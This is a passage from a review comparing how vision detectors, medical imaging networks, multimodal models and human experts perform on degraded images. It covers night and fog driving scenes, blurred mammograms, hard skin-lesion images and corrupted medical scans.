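*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* avoids some of these problems by training five detectors on the same 12,424 clear-day images from BDD100K. The researchers then tested the detectors, without further training, on images of real fog, rain, snow and darkness from another dataset, ACDC. The drops in the table are relative to each detector's own score on clear days.

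| Detector | mAP50, clear | mAP50, night | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector's score fell most at night. Faster R-CNN had the smallest relative drop, but the two larger YOLO models scored higher at night because their clear-day scores were higher. DETR looks the most fragile, but its score was already very low on clear days. All five networks used the same learning rate and number of training passes, which may not have suited DETR.

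Fog appears harmless here, but the evidence is weak because the clear and foggy frames come from different collections, with different streets and cameras, and the foggy set contains only 23 buses. If the foggy scenes were easier, that could have hidden a real loss. The people in DriveBench did badly in fog, but that fog was simulated and probably of a different density, so their results don't show that detectors cope with fog better than people do.

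The night average also depends heavily on very few objects. Trucks count for a quarter of the score, but the night images contain only 22 of them. There are far more examples of cars and people. Scores fell by 73% to 91% for trucks, compared with 22% to 34% for cars and 35% to 49% for people.

YOLO11m's losses for people were mostly missed pedestrians. Its recall for people fell from 55% on clear days to 36% at night, while its precision barely changed, from 75% to 74%. Its confidence scores also stayed accurate, with an average calibration error of under two percentage points at night. Calibration covers only the boxes that a detector returns, not the pedestrians it misses, so a supervisor could mistake good calibration for a sign that the system was working well.

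None of these detectors was trained on night images, so they may have failed because the scenes were unfamiliar or because darkness removed the information needed to find an object. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to test a second set of detectors, trained on night images, on the same frames.

### Detectors that take text prompts

An open-vocabulary detector falls between the two kinds of system. Its user types the names or descriptions of objects, and it returns boxes around whatever matches. It isn't limited to a fixed list of categories, but it can't hold a conversation. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested six families of these detectors on everyday photographs with simulated pixelation, motion blur and heat shimmer. The table shows how pixelation affected some of them.

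| Detector | Score, clean (%) | Score, pixelated (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World XL | 47.5 | 12.6 | 27% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLEE-Lite | 53.7 | 26.9 | 50% |
| GLEE-Plus | 60.3 | 42.2 | 70% |
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |

YOLO-World and GLIP-T performed about equally well on clean pictures, but GLIP-T kept twice as much of its score on degraded ones. Pathak and colleagues attribute such differences mostly to the vision backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features. YOLO-World has a convolutional backbone, and GLIP-T has a transformer. The three versions of GLEE also allow a useful comparison because they share a design but have different backbones. GLEE-Lite, the only convolutional one, kept the least of its score.

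The later training that connects images to language mattered less. Four versions of another detector, MM-GDINO-T, with the same backbone but different mixtures of training data, kept between 58% and 61%. Once a distortion had damaged the visual features, text descriptions did little to make up for the loss. However, each backbone also had its own earlier training, and larger ones have often had more of it. The study therefore traces the robustness to the backbone but does not fully separate the effect of its architecture from that of its training.

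These findings cast some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation that multimodal models succeed because reasoning about the whole scene makes up for damaged detail. Gemini 3 may instead have a better vision component, trained on a wider range of weather. But Pathak and colleagues haven't ruled out reasoning as a cause, because chat models use language more extensively than open-vocabulary detectors do. Researchers could test the role of reasoning by giving a multimodal model cropped objects without the surrounding scene and seeing whether its advantage disappears.

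The results also depend on the choice of photographs. Pixelation impaired the detection of small objects more than large ones, and detectors lost more of their accuracy when a picture contained more than about three objects. A busy road has many small, distant objects, so a detector that seems robust on photographs of single objects may be much less robust in traffic.

### Drivers who notice the light first

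At night, drivers often know that a car is coming before they can see it, because its headlights may light up a guardrail, a bend in the road or the trees. In 2020, Oldenziel and colleagues, working with the carmaker Porsche, compared test drivers with a car's camera system. The drivers noticed oncoming vehicles 1.7 seconds earlier on average, according to *A Dataset for Provident Vehicle Detection at Night* (Saralajew, Ohnemus and colleagues, 2021). If both cars are travelling at 80 km/h, they get about 75 metres closer in that time.

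This is the clearest evidence here of people outperforming a vision system on real roads, but the two had different tasks. Drivers could respond to any sign of an approaching vehicle, whereas the camera system could respond only once the vehicle itself was in view. The drivers also saw the road directly, with its full range of brightness, rather than in the camera's images. We therefore can't infer from the 1.7-second figure how a driver and a detector would compare on the same dark frame, or whether a multimodal model would use the reflections.

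Oldenziel and colleagues also trained a Faster R-CNN to find reflections, using about 700 images. It learned the task to some extent but produced many false boxes. Saralajew and colleagues suspect that the labels were part of the cause. The labels marked only the strongest reflection from each vehicle, so a correct box around a weaker one counted as a false positive.

Experts also disagreed about where to draw these boxes. When several of them boxed the same reflection, the median IoU between their boxes was 59%, and for a headlamp it was 52%. The experiment was small, but it gives a rough estimate of the best people can do at placing boxes around lights at night. At the usual threshold of 50%, a test that treated one expert's box as correct would count many of the other experts' boxes as errors. Some of a detector's apparent errors at night could likewise reflect uncertainty about where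 a glow begins and ends.

Saralajew and colleagues marked lights with points instead of boxes in their collection of 59,746 night images. In 43% of the vehicle positions they marked, the vehicle was not yet directly visible. They note that a person can sometimes infer an oncoming vehicle from a single frame, although watching the scene develop makes the judgement more certain. Researchers could use these frames to compare how well drivers, detectors and multimodal models judge whether a vehicle is approaching.

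*Provident Vehicle Detection at Night for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Ewecker, Asan and colleagues, 2021) shows that a machine can use the same clues as drivers. The test car finds patches of light in the camera image with simple rules, uses a neural network to decide which come from headlights, and then tracks them. It can adjust its high beam before the other car comes into view. The car uses an ordinary front camera and a small network, so much of the drivers' lead over the earlier system probably came from what engineers had designed that system to look for.

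## Clinicians and specialist networks on the same difficult images

Radiologists and specialist networks have read the same degraded scans under controlled conditions, but drivers and detectors have not been compared this way on road scenes. In the mammography experiment by Makino and colleagues, blur made networks worse at recognising one group of breast cancers but had almost no effect on radiologists, which suggests that the networks relied on different image detail. A 2026 study of skin images seems to point the other way, because experienced dermatologists usually failed on the images that five networks got wrong. The results are compatible because the mammography experiment measured the effect of changing the images, while the skin study started with images that the networks had already got wrong.

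### Blurring mammograms by a measured amount

Makino and colleagues blurred the mammograms with a Gaussian low-pass filter. The filter treats an image as a sum of light and dark waves. Long waves make up the broad areas of brightness, and short ones make up edges, specks and fine texture. The filter weakens the short waves and then rebuilds the image. It multiplies the strength of each wave by

M = exp(−D² ÷ 2D₀²)

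Here D is the wave's frequency, in cycles per millimetre of breast, and D₀ is the cutoff frequency that sets the severity. The severities are easier to picture as wavelengths (1 ÷ D₀). With a cutoff wavelength of 1 mm, a 4 mm wave keeps 97% of its strength, a 1 mm wave keeps 61%, and a 0.5 mm wave keeps 14%.

The nine severity levels were no filtering and eight filter cutoffs from 0.17 to 4 mm. In earlier research, radiologists could see simulated blur once movement reached about 0.4 mm, so radiologists may not have noticed the three mildest filters. Leaving those three out does not change the conclusions.

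The ten radiologists had varying levels of experience and chose their own equipment and reading techniques. They gave a yes-or-no answer on whether each breast contained cancer. Of the 1,440 breasts in the 720 exams, 62 had cancer, 356 had a benign finding and 1,022 had not needed a biopsy.

The five networks of the main design zoom in on suspicious areas but process one image at a time. The researchers repeated the test with an older design that processes several views together but can't zoom in, and reached the same conclusions.

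### Separating the effect of blur from everything else

Each exam has only about one human reading per severity, because no radiologist read it twice. If radiologists found fewer cancers at one severity, the cause might be blur, but it might also be harder cases or more cautious readers. The statistical model separates these influences. It gives the probability that a reader answers "malignant" as

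P = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The four terms are:

- b, the baseline for the type of lesion
- μ, how suspicious this particular breast looks
- γ, the effect of this severity of blur on this type of lesion
- ν, this reader's tendency to call this type of lesion malignant

If b, μ and ν add up to 1 for a given breast and reader, the reader calls the sharp image malignant 73% of the time. A γ of −1 lowers this to 50%, and a γ of −2 lowers it to 27%. The model estimates a single γ for all readers, so it can't show whether some radiologists cope with blur better than others.

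A negative γ means only that readers say "malignant" less often, which could reflect fewer false alarms as well as more missed cancers. Makino and colleagues therefore also measured class separability, or how well a viewer's answers distinguish breasts with cancer from the rest. They used the fitted model to simulate an answer for every exam at every severity . Then they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

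KS = the largest gap, at any cutoff score, between the share of cancers above it and the share of other breasts above it

If 80% of breasts with cancer and 30% of other breasts score above the best cutoff, KS is 0.5. A KS of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0 means they don't separate them at all.

Makino and colleagues compared radiologists on blurred mammograms only with radiologists on sharp ones, and did the same for networks. They considered the testing conditions too different to rank radiologists against networks. Their results therefore show whether blur affected each group, but not which group was more accurate on blurred mammograms.

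### Microcalcifications and soft-tissue lesions

The cancers fall into two groups. Microcalcifications are tiny specks that radiologists often have to magnify. Soft-tissue lesions include masses, asymmetries (denser areas in one breast) and architectural distortions, where the tissue looks pulled inwards. Soft-tissue lesions are usually more spread out, so radiologists consider a larger part of the image.

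| Class separability under blur | Radiologists | Networks trained on sharp images | Networks trained on blurred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications | Falls under mild blur, then levels off | Steady under mild blur, then falls | Falls slightly less |
| Soft-tissue lesions | Almost no change | Falls | Almost no change |

Radiologists and networks both became worse at recognising microcalcifications, as expected for such small details, but at different severities of image degradation. In a 2020 preprint, the researchers took this difference as a sign that the two used different fine detail. In the published 2022 version, they call the evidence inconclusive, which seems the better reading because both got worse.

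The soft-tissue result is clearer, but it comes from only 30 malignant cases. With ten radiologists and nine severities, there were about 33 human readings of these cancers per severity. If radiologists recognised 70% of them, the margin of error at any one severity would be about 16 percentage points. Their results stayed flat across the severities, so a large loss is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. A loss was easier to detect in the networks' results because they supplied 150 readings per severity.

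The finding also doesn't justify accepting blurred mammograms. Makino and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which simulated motion blur made radiologists worse at detecting malignant lesions. Real blur may affect only part of an image, and Nowakowska, Vescoli and colleagues note that the harm depends on where the blur falls (*Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography*, 2024).

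### Why pooling the lesions hides the difference

When Makino and colleagues combined the two groups of lesions, radiologists and networks appeared about equally sensitive to blur. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. A hypothetical test with 100 cancers shows how it can happen:

| Cancers found | Radiologists, sharp | Radiologists, blurred | Networks, sharp | Networks, blurred |
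|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcalcifications (50) | 40 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Soft-tissue lesions (50) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 25 |
| All cancers (100) | 75 | 55 | 75 | 55 |

Blur caused the radiologists to miss 20 more microcalcifications but no more soft-tissue lesions, while the networks missed ten more of each. The totals in the bottom row are the same, so they don't show that a radiologist could catch some of the networks' new mistakes on soft tissue.

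The same problem could exist within the soft-tissue group. Architectural distortions often appear as thin lines radiating from a point, which blur makes hard to see. Radiologists may therefore have lost accuracy on distortions, but the exams contained only four malignant ones, too few to affect the average much. Makino and colleagues combined the soft-tissue lesions because they had so few, and they acknowledge that the choice of groups strongly influences the conclusions.

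### Blurring inside and outside the suspicious regions

To locate the fine detail the networks used, the researchers asked seven radiologists to read 120 of the exams, including all those with cancer. When the radiologists judged a breast malignant, they drew up to three boxes on each view around the areas they found most suspicious. The researchers then gave the networks trained on sharp images three versions of the exams, blurred inside the boxes, outside them or everywhere.

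For soft-tissue lesions, blurring outside the radiologists' boxes reduced the networks' class separability about as much as blurring the whole image did. Blurring inside the boxes had much less effect. The networks therefore seemed to depend on fine detail scattered across the breast, mostly outside the boxes.

For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes had a similar effect to mild blur everywhere, so at this level of detail the networks relied mainly on the same areas as the radiologists. With more severe blur, the effect inside the boxes levelled off, while blur outside them kept reducing separability.

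These results don't prove that there were signs of cancer outside the boxes. The area outside is much larger, so blurring it changes more of the image. It also produces a picture that is sharp in some places and blurred in others, unlike any in the networks' training data, and that difference alone could explain some of the loss.

### What training on blurred images changed

Makino and colleagues tested the effect of unfamiliarity by training networks on mammograms with the same blur as the test images. For soft-tissue lesions, these networks distinguished breasts with cancer from those without about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images. Most of the original drop in performance had therefore occurred because the blur was unfamiliar rather than because it removed necessary information. Networks trained on sharp images had learned to depend on fine detail that they didn't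 need to recognise these lesions.

For microcalcifications, training on blurred images helped only slightly, and severe blur still clearly reduced the networks' performance because the filter had removed information they needed. Their class separability still fell less than the radiologists' did, which the researchers suggest could be a significant advantage in the clinic.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the radiologists, who had no chance to retrain on filtered mammograms. It also assumes that the blur in training matches the blur in use, but a hospital does not know how blurred the next image will be. *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction* describes a possible solution, tested on microscope slides of breast cancer. Researchers trained networks to specialise in different levels of blur, then used a measure of sharpness to choose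 a network for each part of a slide. This improved performance on slides with uneven blur.

### Spurious detail or signs that people miss

In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues called the fine detail that networks used for soft-tissue lesions "spurious" because radiologists didn't need it. The published version drops the word, which was sensible because a detail can be related to cancer even if radiologists don't need it.

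The suspicion is still reasonable, because medical networks have often learned the wrong cues. Makino and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that associated surgical ink marks with melanoma. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer* reports that, in a widely used collection of skin images, about half of the pictures of benign lesions include a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. A network could score well on this collection partly by detecting patches. All the mammograms came from one institution, so the networks might have learned similar cues specific to that institution.

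The preprint suggests a less troubling explanation, which is that networks rely on the borders of soft-tissue lesions, which blur removes, while radiologists use the bright interior, which survives. Relying on borders would still be a weakness, because dense breast tissue can hide them. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the experiment on suspicious regions, because many lesion borders should have been inside the boxes, where blurring had little effect.

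There is also good evidence that mammograms contain signs of cancer beyond the visible lesion. Radiologists can tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after a brief glimpse. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) showed that they can also do this with some earlier mammograms of women who later developed cancer. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that this first impression adds information to what radiologists or machines get from a detailed inspection.

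Fine detail in mammograms may carry some early signs of cancer. In *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, Raat and Evans (2023) showed 34 radiologists a series of mammograms, each for half a second. Some came from women who had no visible sign of cancer at the time but developed it within three years. Removing the coarsest detail (the lowest spatial frequencies) and brightening what remained raised the radiologists' AUC for recognising these women's mammograms by about 0.13.

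But "fine detail" means something different in this experiment. Its filters removed waves longer than a cutoff, and the cutoff that worked best kept waves that fit at least five times into the height of the picture. If the picture showed 20 cm of breast, those waves were up to 40 mm long. Makino and colleagues' most severe filter had a cutoff of 4 mm, so it left most waves of that size intact. The early signs could therefore be in coarser detail than the networks used.

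The glimpse results are also inconsistent. Only two of Raat and Evans's four filters helped with the early mammograms, and the benefit did not change steadily with filter strength. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists agreed poorly with one another (intraclass correlation 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement).

For soft-tissue lesions, the best evidence comes from the networks trained on blurred images, which did about as well without fine detail. The detail was therefore probably redundant for most of these cancers, whether or not it had anything to do with disease. But a network that depends on redundant detail can still fail when an image is blurred.

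This does not rule out useful signs in other cancers. The statistical model had a separate category for cancers that are invisible on a mammogram, but Makino and colleagues left it out of their blur analysis. A sign that people miss would matter most in those cases. Researchers could look for one by testing whether networks trained on sharp images detect these cancers better than networks trained on blurred images, preferably using mammograms from other hospitals and machines. If they still did better on those mammograms, cues specific to the original hospitals or machines would be a less likely explanation.

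The results also do not show whether radiologists and networks missed the same individual cancers, because Makino and colleagues report average effects rather than error consistency. They have published all the predictions, so other researchers could calculate error consistency, but the estimate would be rough because each exam has only about one human reading at each severity.

### Skin images that defeat both networks and dermatologists

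In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that AI and experts share. They used ISIC 2019, a public collection of dermatoscopic images (magnified pictures of skin lesions). The task was to choose among eight diagnoses, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

The researchers divided the collection into five parts and trained each of five network designs five times, keeping a different part back for testing each time. Every image therefore received five diagnoses from networks that had not trained on it. All five diagnoses were wrong for 823 images. To estimate how many such images to expect by chance, the researchers randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. Each shuffle usually produced between zero and three.

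The networks' errors clearly coincided, but the networks had similar designs and learned from the same pictures, so they could have learned the same mistakes. To check whether the images were difficult for people too, Cino and colleagues asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, to diagnose 190 of the 823 images, along with 80 control images that all five networks had got right.

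The dermatologists saw the images in random order, without knowing the recorded diagnosis. They could enlarge each image and see some information about the patient. The researchers took the majority diagnosis for each image, and a second reading by the most experienced dermatologist helped break ties. They excluded uncertain answers, images without a majority and, from the difficult group, images the dermatologists considered too poor.

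| | Control images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 74 | 152 |
| Majority diagnosis correct | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the recorded diagnosis (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Melanomas recognised | 9 of 10 | 31 of 58 |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 5 of 8 | 0 of 14 |

On the difficult images, the dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the recorded diagnosis barely more often than expected by chance. Agreement here is measured by a kappa that compares the diagnoses themselves, unlike error consistency. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on these images, which seem to be ambiguous even to experts.

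The difficult group's much larger share of melanomas does not explain the fall in accuracy. The dermatologists' accuracy falls even further, from 66% to 23%, if each of the eight diagnoses counts equally.

Wrong labels could also explain the shared failures, because correct answers from both networks and dermatologists would be marked as errors. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of the difficult images, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed the label for 245 of them. Label errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although the evidence for the remaining images is less direct.

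The dermatologists' majority was also wrong on 107 of the 152 difficult images, so about 70% of these network errors were shared. On the other 45, the dermatologists' majority was right and all five networks were wrong. On 25 of the 74 control images, the dermatologists' majority was wrong but all five networks were right. Even in this study of shared errors, the dermatologists and the networks could have corrected many of each other's mistakes.

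These proportions don't apply to the whole collection, because the researchers chose only images that every network got right or every network got wrong. The contrast between the two groups is therefore probably sharper than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't compare the wrong answers, so a network and a dermatologist who both missed a melanoma may have mistaken it for different things.

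### How much image quality explained

Cino and colleagues call image quality "a primary driver" of the shared failures in their abstract, but their results don't support this. The dermatologists flagged only 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise inadequate. Even if all 18 had been in the difficult group, they would have made up less than 10% of it. The researchers also removed the flagged images from that group before calculating the dermatologists' accuracy, so the kappa of 0.08 comes from images the dermatologists had not flagged.

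Poor image quality may still explain some of the networks' errors. Cino and colleagues report that bad images were notably more common in the difficult group, but they don't give separate counts. They are more cautious in their conclusion than in the abstract, writing that quality only partly explains the problem and that the reason for the shared errors remains open.

They also tried to find blurred images automatically. A threshold strict enough to catch 15 of the 18 flagged images would also have discarded 37% of the good ones. Closer inspection of the 50 worst-scoring images revealed another 18 of low quality, so the collection contains more poor images than the dermatologists saw.

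The study is therefore better evidence about ambiguous lesions than about image corruption. To test whether blur makes networks and dermatologists fail on the same images, researchers could blur the control images by measured amounts and show them to both. Makino and colleagues' results suggest the answer may depend on the type of lesion.

### Small changes that alter a diagnosis

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, trained networks to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. The networks matched or exceeded dermatologists on standard measures. But rotating and flipping the test images and changing their brightness and contrast led to wrong predictions for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the set of images.

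Rotating or flipping an image removes almost no information, so lost detail can't explain all these errors. Unfamiliarity is not an obvious explanation either, because the networks had seen similar changes during training. Averaging a network's predictions over several altered copies of each image did not improve accuracy.

Ordinary variation between photographs also changed the network's decisions. In one set of images, this happened for 24 (30%) of the 79 lesions photographed more than once at the same clinic visit.

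These percentages make the networks look more erratic than their underlying scores were. The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma after a simple alteration was only 0.014. But in one set of images, the network flagged a lesion when the probability exceeded 20.9%, so a change from 20% to 22% reversed its decision. A lesion counted as unreliable if any one of several alterations caused a reversal. Even a reversal caused by a small change in probability would still affect the patient.

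Dermatologists judged only the original images, so the study can't show that these failures were specific to machines. A dermatologist is unlikely to change a diagnosis because a picture is upside down, but dermatologists might also have judged some photographs differently when the lighting or angle changed.

Newer studies have tested networks on more realistic variation, but they don't answer this question. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested a commercially approved network on a dermatoscopic image and an ordinary close-up photograph of each of 350 lesions. The network detected 88.2% of the malignant lesions in the dermatoscopic images but only 60.5% in the close-ups. It also raised fewer false alarms on the close-ups, and lowering its threshold for calling a lesion malignant recovered about a third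 of the lost detections. The close-ups were a different type of image from those the network had trained on, not corrupted copies, and no clinicians took the test.

Anriot and colleagues included many more clinicians in a 2026 study. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, 652 physicians diagnosed cases from a set of 1,117 that kept the variable image quality of routine practice. Smith's *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses* (2026) reports that the best network, a version of PanDerm that used only dermatoscopic images, was right 72.2% of the time. Physicians with less than three years' experience were right 68.2% of the time, while experienced ones did better than the network. These are averages over good and poor images, so they don't show how much image quality affected the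 physicians or the network.

Some specialist networks lose very little accuracy when images are degraded. *A spatial adaptive multi-scale ConvNeXt framework* describes a network that classifies cross-sectional scans of the retina. Its accuracy was 98.39% on clean scans and stayed within about 0.36 percentage points of that under noise, blur and changes in brightness. No clinicians read the same scans, so we don't know whether the blur was too mild to affect a person's reading as well.

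## Multimodal models on degraded scans, compared with medical networks and clinicians

Multimodal models usually lose a few percentage points of accuracy when a scan is mildly degraded, but many are only slightly more accurate than guessing before the degradation. They often give a diagnosis even when a scan is too poor to read. Two radiologists were more accurate than three multimodal models on ordinary, often imperfect chest X-rays, but that study did not measure how much poor image quality reduced the accuracy of the radiologists or the models.

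### Small losses from a low starting point

Cheng and colleagues used three sets of 200 images, each half normal and half abnormal: brain MRI scans for tumours, cross-sectional retinal scans for macular disease, and chest X-rays for pneumonia or COVID-19. They tested GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2, the medical model MedGemma and the caption-matching system BiomedCLIP. The first two columns of figures are their averages, and the last two are rough conversions.

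| Scans | Accuracy, clean | Relative change, weak artefacts | Change in points | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | −2 | 85% |
| Retina | 60.2% | −9.1% | −5 | 47% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | −6 | 39% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so weak artefacts removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing on retinal scans and X-rays, although the relative changes look modest.

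The models also differed widely in accuracy, which the averages don't show. BiomedCLIP was the most accurate on clean MRI scans (77.0%) and X-rays (76.0%), and GPT-4o was the most accurate on clean retinal scans (77.8%). Llama 3.2 called most scans diseased and MedGemma called most of them normal, which gives a score near 50% whatever the image shows. A steady score from either model on degraded scans would therefore be as weak a sign of robustness as LLaVA-1.5's was in DriveBench.

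Some artefacts raised accuracy. Light cropping of brain scans improved the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13.3%, to 73.9%, perhaps because it removed blank background and made the tumour more prominent. Uneven brightness improved GPT-4o's score on brain scans by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues counted refusals as errors and suggest that GPT-4o may have refused fewer questions about the altered scans, so this gain may be unrelated to how well it interpreted them.

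On chest X-rays, the Claude models detected more of the diseased cases when weak artefacts were added, but their overall accuracy fell. Healthy lungs look dark on an X-ray and many lung diseases add pale patches, so an artefact that lightens the image can make a model more likely to label it diseased. The model can then catch more true cases while also raising more false alarms.

No clinicians took this test, so we can't tell which of the models' errors a radiologist would have avoided, though a radiologist should have been able to read the scans with weak artefacts.

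### Larger tests and newer models

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 multimodal models on 24,894 question-answer pairs covering 18 kinds of degradation and seven kinds of medical image. Three radiologists set two severity levels for each kind of degradation. The milder one leaves the diagnostic features intact, and the harsher one makes diagnosis difficult but still possible. The radiologists also removed questions that could no longer be answered from the degraded image or that could be answered from the text alone.

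The radiologists judged whether a diagnosis was possible, which ties severity to what experts think is readable. A software setting can't do this. But the radiologists did not answer the questions, so we don't know how much accuracy they would have lost.

The table gives accuracy on degraded images, averaged over six types of question, and the loss compared with clean images.

| Model | Accuracy, degraded | Loss in points |
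|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2% | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.1% | 3.1 |
| Average of all 40 | 36.6% | 3.0 |

GPT-5.1's loss looks unusually large in this average, which weights every type of question equally even though, judging by the scores, some types had only 50 or 60 questions. When Liu and colleagues averaged by type of degradation instead, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 each lost 4.2 points.

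GPT-5 was 17 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the degraded images, but degradation lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount. Newer models may therefore read poor scans much better without being any less sensitive to degradation. GPT-5.1 is the newest major commercial model in these tests, and companies have released stronger ones since, so the results don't show how accurately the best models of late 2026 read degraded scans.

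### A 36-point loss that needs checking

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a far larger loss for one of the same models. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and three medical models (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5) on 40 kinds of corruption. They set severity by the image's structural similarity to the original, from barely changed (0.90 to 0.98) to heavily altered (0.50 to 0.59).

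On questions about scans, Gemini had the best accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but also lost the most when the images were degraded, 36.1 points. GPT-4o-mini started at 50.0% and lost about six points, while MedGemma lost only 3.1.

Gemini's loss is hard to reconcile with the other results. Motion blur and Gaussian blur, the most damaging corruptions for these questions, reportedly lowered scores by around eight points each. But if Gemini lost 36.1 points and MedGemma's loss of 3.1 was the smallest, the five models must have lost at least 9.7 points on average, more than the reported loss from the worst corruption. The two figures may come from different severities, or one of them may leave Gemini out.

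Liu and colleagues found that the same Gemini model lost less than three points. Some of Cui and colleagues' images were probably more heavily degraded, but GPT-4o-mini's losses in the two studies were much closer, at about six and three points. Gemini may have declined to answer questions about poor images, or replied in a form that the scoring program could not read. Until someone checks the replies, the 36-point loss is weak evidence that Gemini is bad at reading degraded scans.

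### Medical training, the task or the tuning method

Cui and colleagues also asked models to draw a box around a structure named in the question, and scored the boxes at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. MedGemma, which had lost the least on questions, fell 43 points on this task, from 65.4% on clean images to 22.3% on corrupted ones. MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%.

Cui and colleagues had first tuned the medical models to draw boxes, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They did not tune the general models, which scored 0% to 10% even on clean images. They conclude that tuning improves a skill but reduces robustness, though the medical models' earlier training and the box-drawing task itself could also explain the lower robustness.

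The medical models lost less than Gemini on the questions, but Liu and colleagues found little difference between types of model. In their tests, medical models lost 2.8 points on average, open general models 2.9 and commercial models 3.2.

*Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison by testing Qwen2.5-VL, a general model, and Lingshu, a medical model from the same family, on CT scans with the streaks that appear when a scanner takes too few views. On questions with fixed answers, Qwen2.5-VL fell from 73.9% to 60.7% and Lingshu only from 78.6% to 77.1%. But Lingshu's training had included data from the collection that supplied the questions, and GPT-5-mini, a general model, also lost only 1.4 points. When the models had to write their own answers, Lingshu lost 15.3 points on a measure of word overlap, slightly more than the 13.1 points Qwen2.5-VL lost.

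Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in larger versions of the pair. Lingshu lost 3.9 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 1.4, although Lingshu was still more accurate on the degraded scans. Medical training seems to help models answer medical questions, but there is little sign that it reliably reduces the accuracy they lose on poor images.

Drawing a box requires more detail from an image than choosing an answer. A blurred scan may still show that a lung is diseased without showing where the disease ends, and a small error can put a box below the threshold. Captions were the least affected, losing under 7% of their score. But that score counts words and phrases shared with a reference caption, so a fluent description with the wrong finding could still score fairly well.

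To isolate the effect of the tuning method, researchers need to tune one model for one task in several ways. Cui and colleagues did this with two networks that outline organs and lesions. Corruption lowered the average IoU by 0.048 after LoRA and by 0.025 after full tuning, which adjusts all the weights. Under common corruptions such as blur and noise, the drop for SAM-Med2D was more than twice as large after LoRA as after full tuning (0.051 compared with 0.019), but for MedSAM the two drops were similar (0.025 and 0.021).

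*SURE-VQA*, which compared tuning methods for medical question answering on three datasets, found that no method was consistently the most robust. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, LoRA even made a model more accurate on corrupted images. The researchers tuned BiomedCLIP on a tenth of the clean training images from five kinds of scan and called the result RobustMedCLIP. They report errors relative to those of the original CLIP, but for pictures of blood cells it is possible to convert these back into approximate accuracies:

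| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 9% | 8% |
| RobustMedCLIP | 80% | 43% |

RobustMedCLIP lost 37 points when images were corrupted and BiomedCLIP lost about one, but RobustMedCLIP still performed better on the corrupted images. After tuning, it did much better on clean images than on corrupted ones, but it had been no better at the task before tuning. On a second collection of smaller images, however, RobustMedCLIP made more errors than BiomedCLIP on corrupted breast and retinal images.

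MedGemma's box-drawing results can be read in the same way. Its score fell steeply to 22.3% on corrupted images, but this was still higher than the untuned general models scored on clean ones. Most likely, the models learned a demanding task from clean images and could not carry it over to degraded ones. LoRA may have made this worse, but Cui and colleagues would need to repeat the box-drawing test with full tuning to show it. They could also include degraded images in the tuning, since Makino and colleagues found that training on blurred mammograms removed most of the networks' losses on soft-tissue lesions.

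### The missing comparison with conventional classifiers

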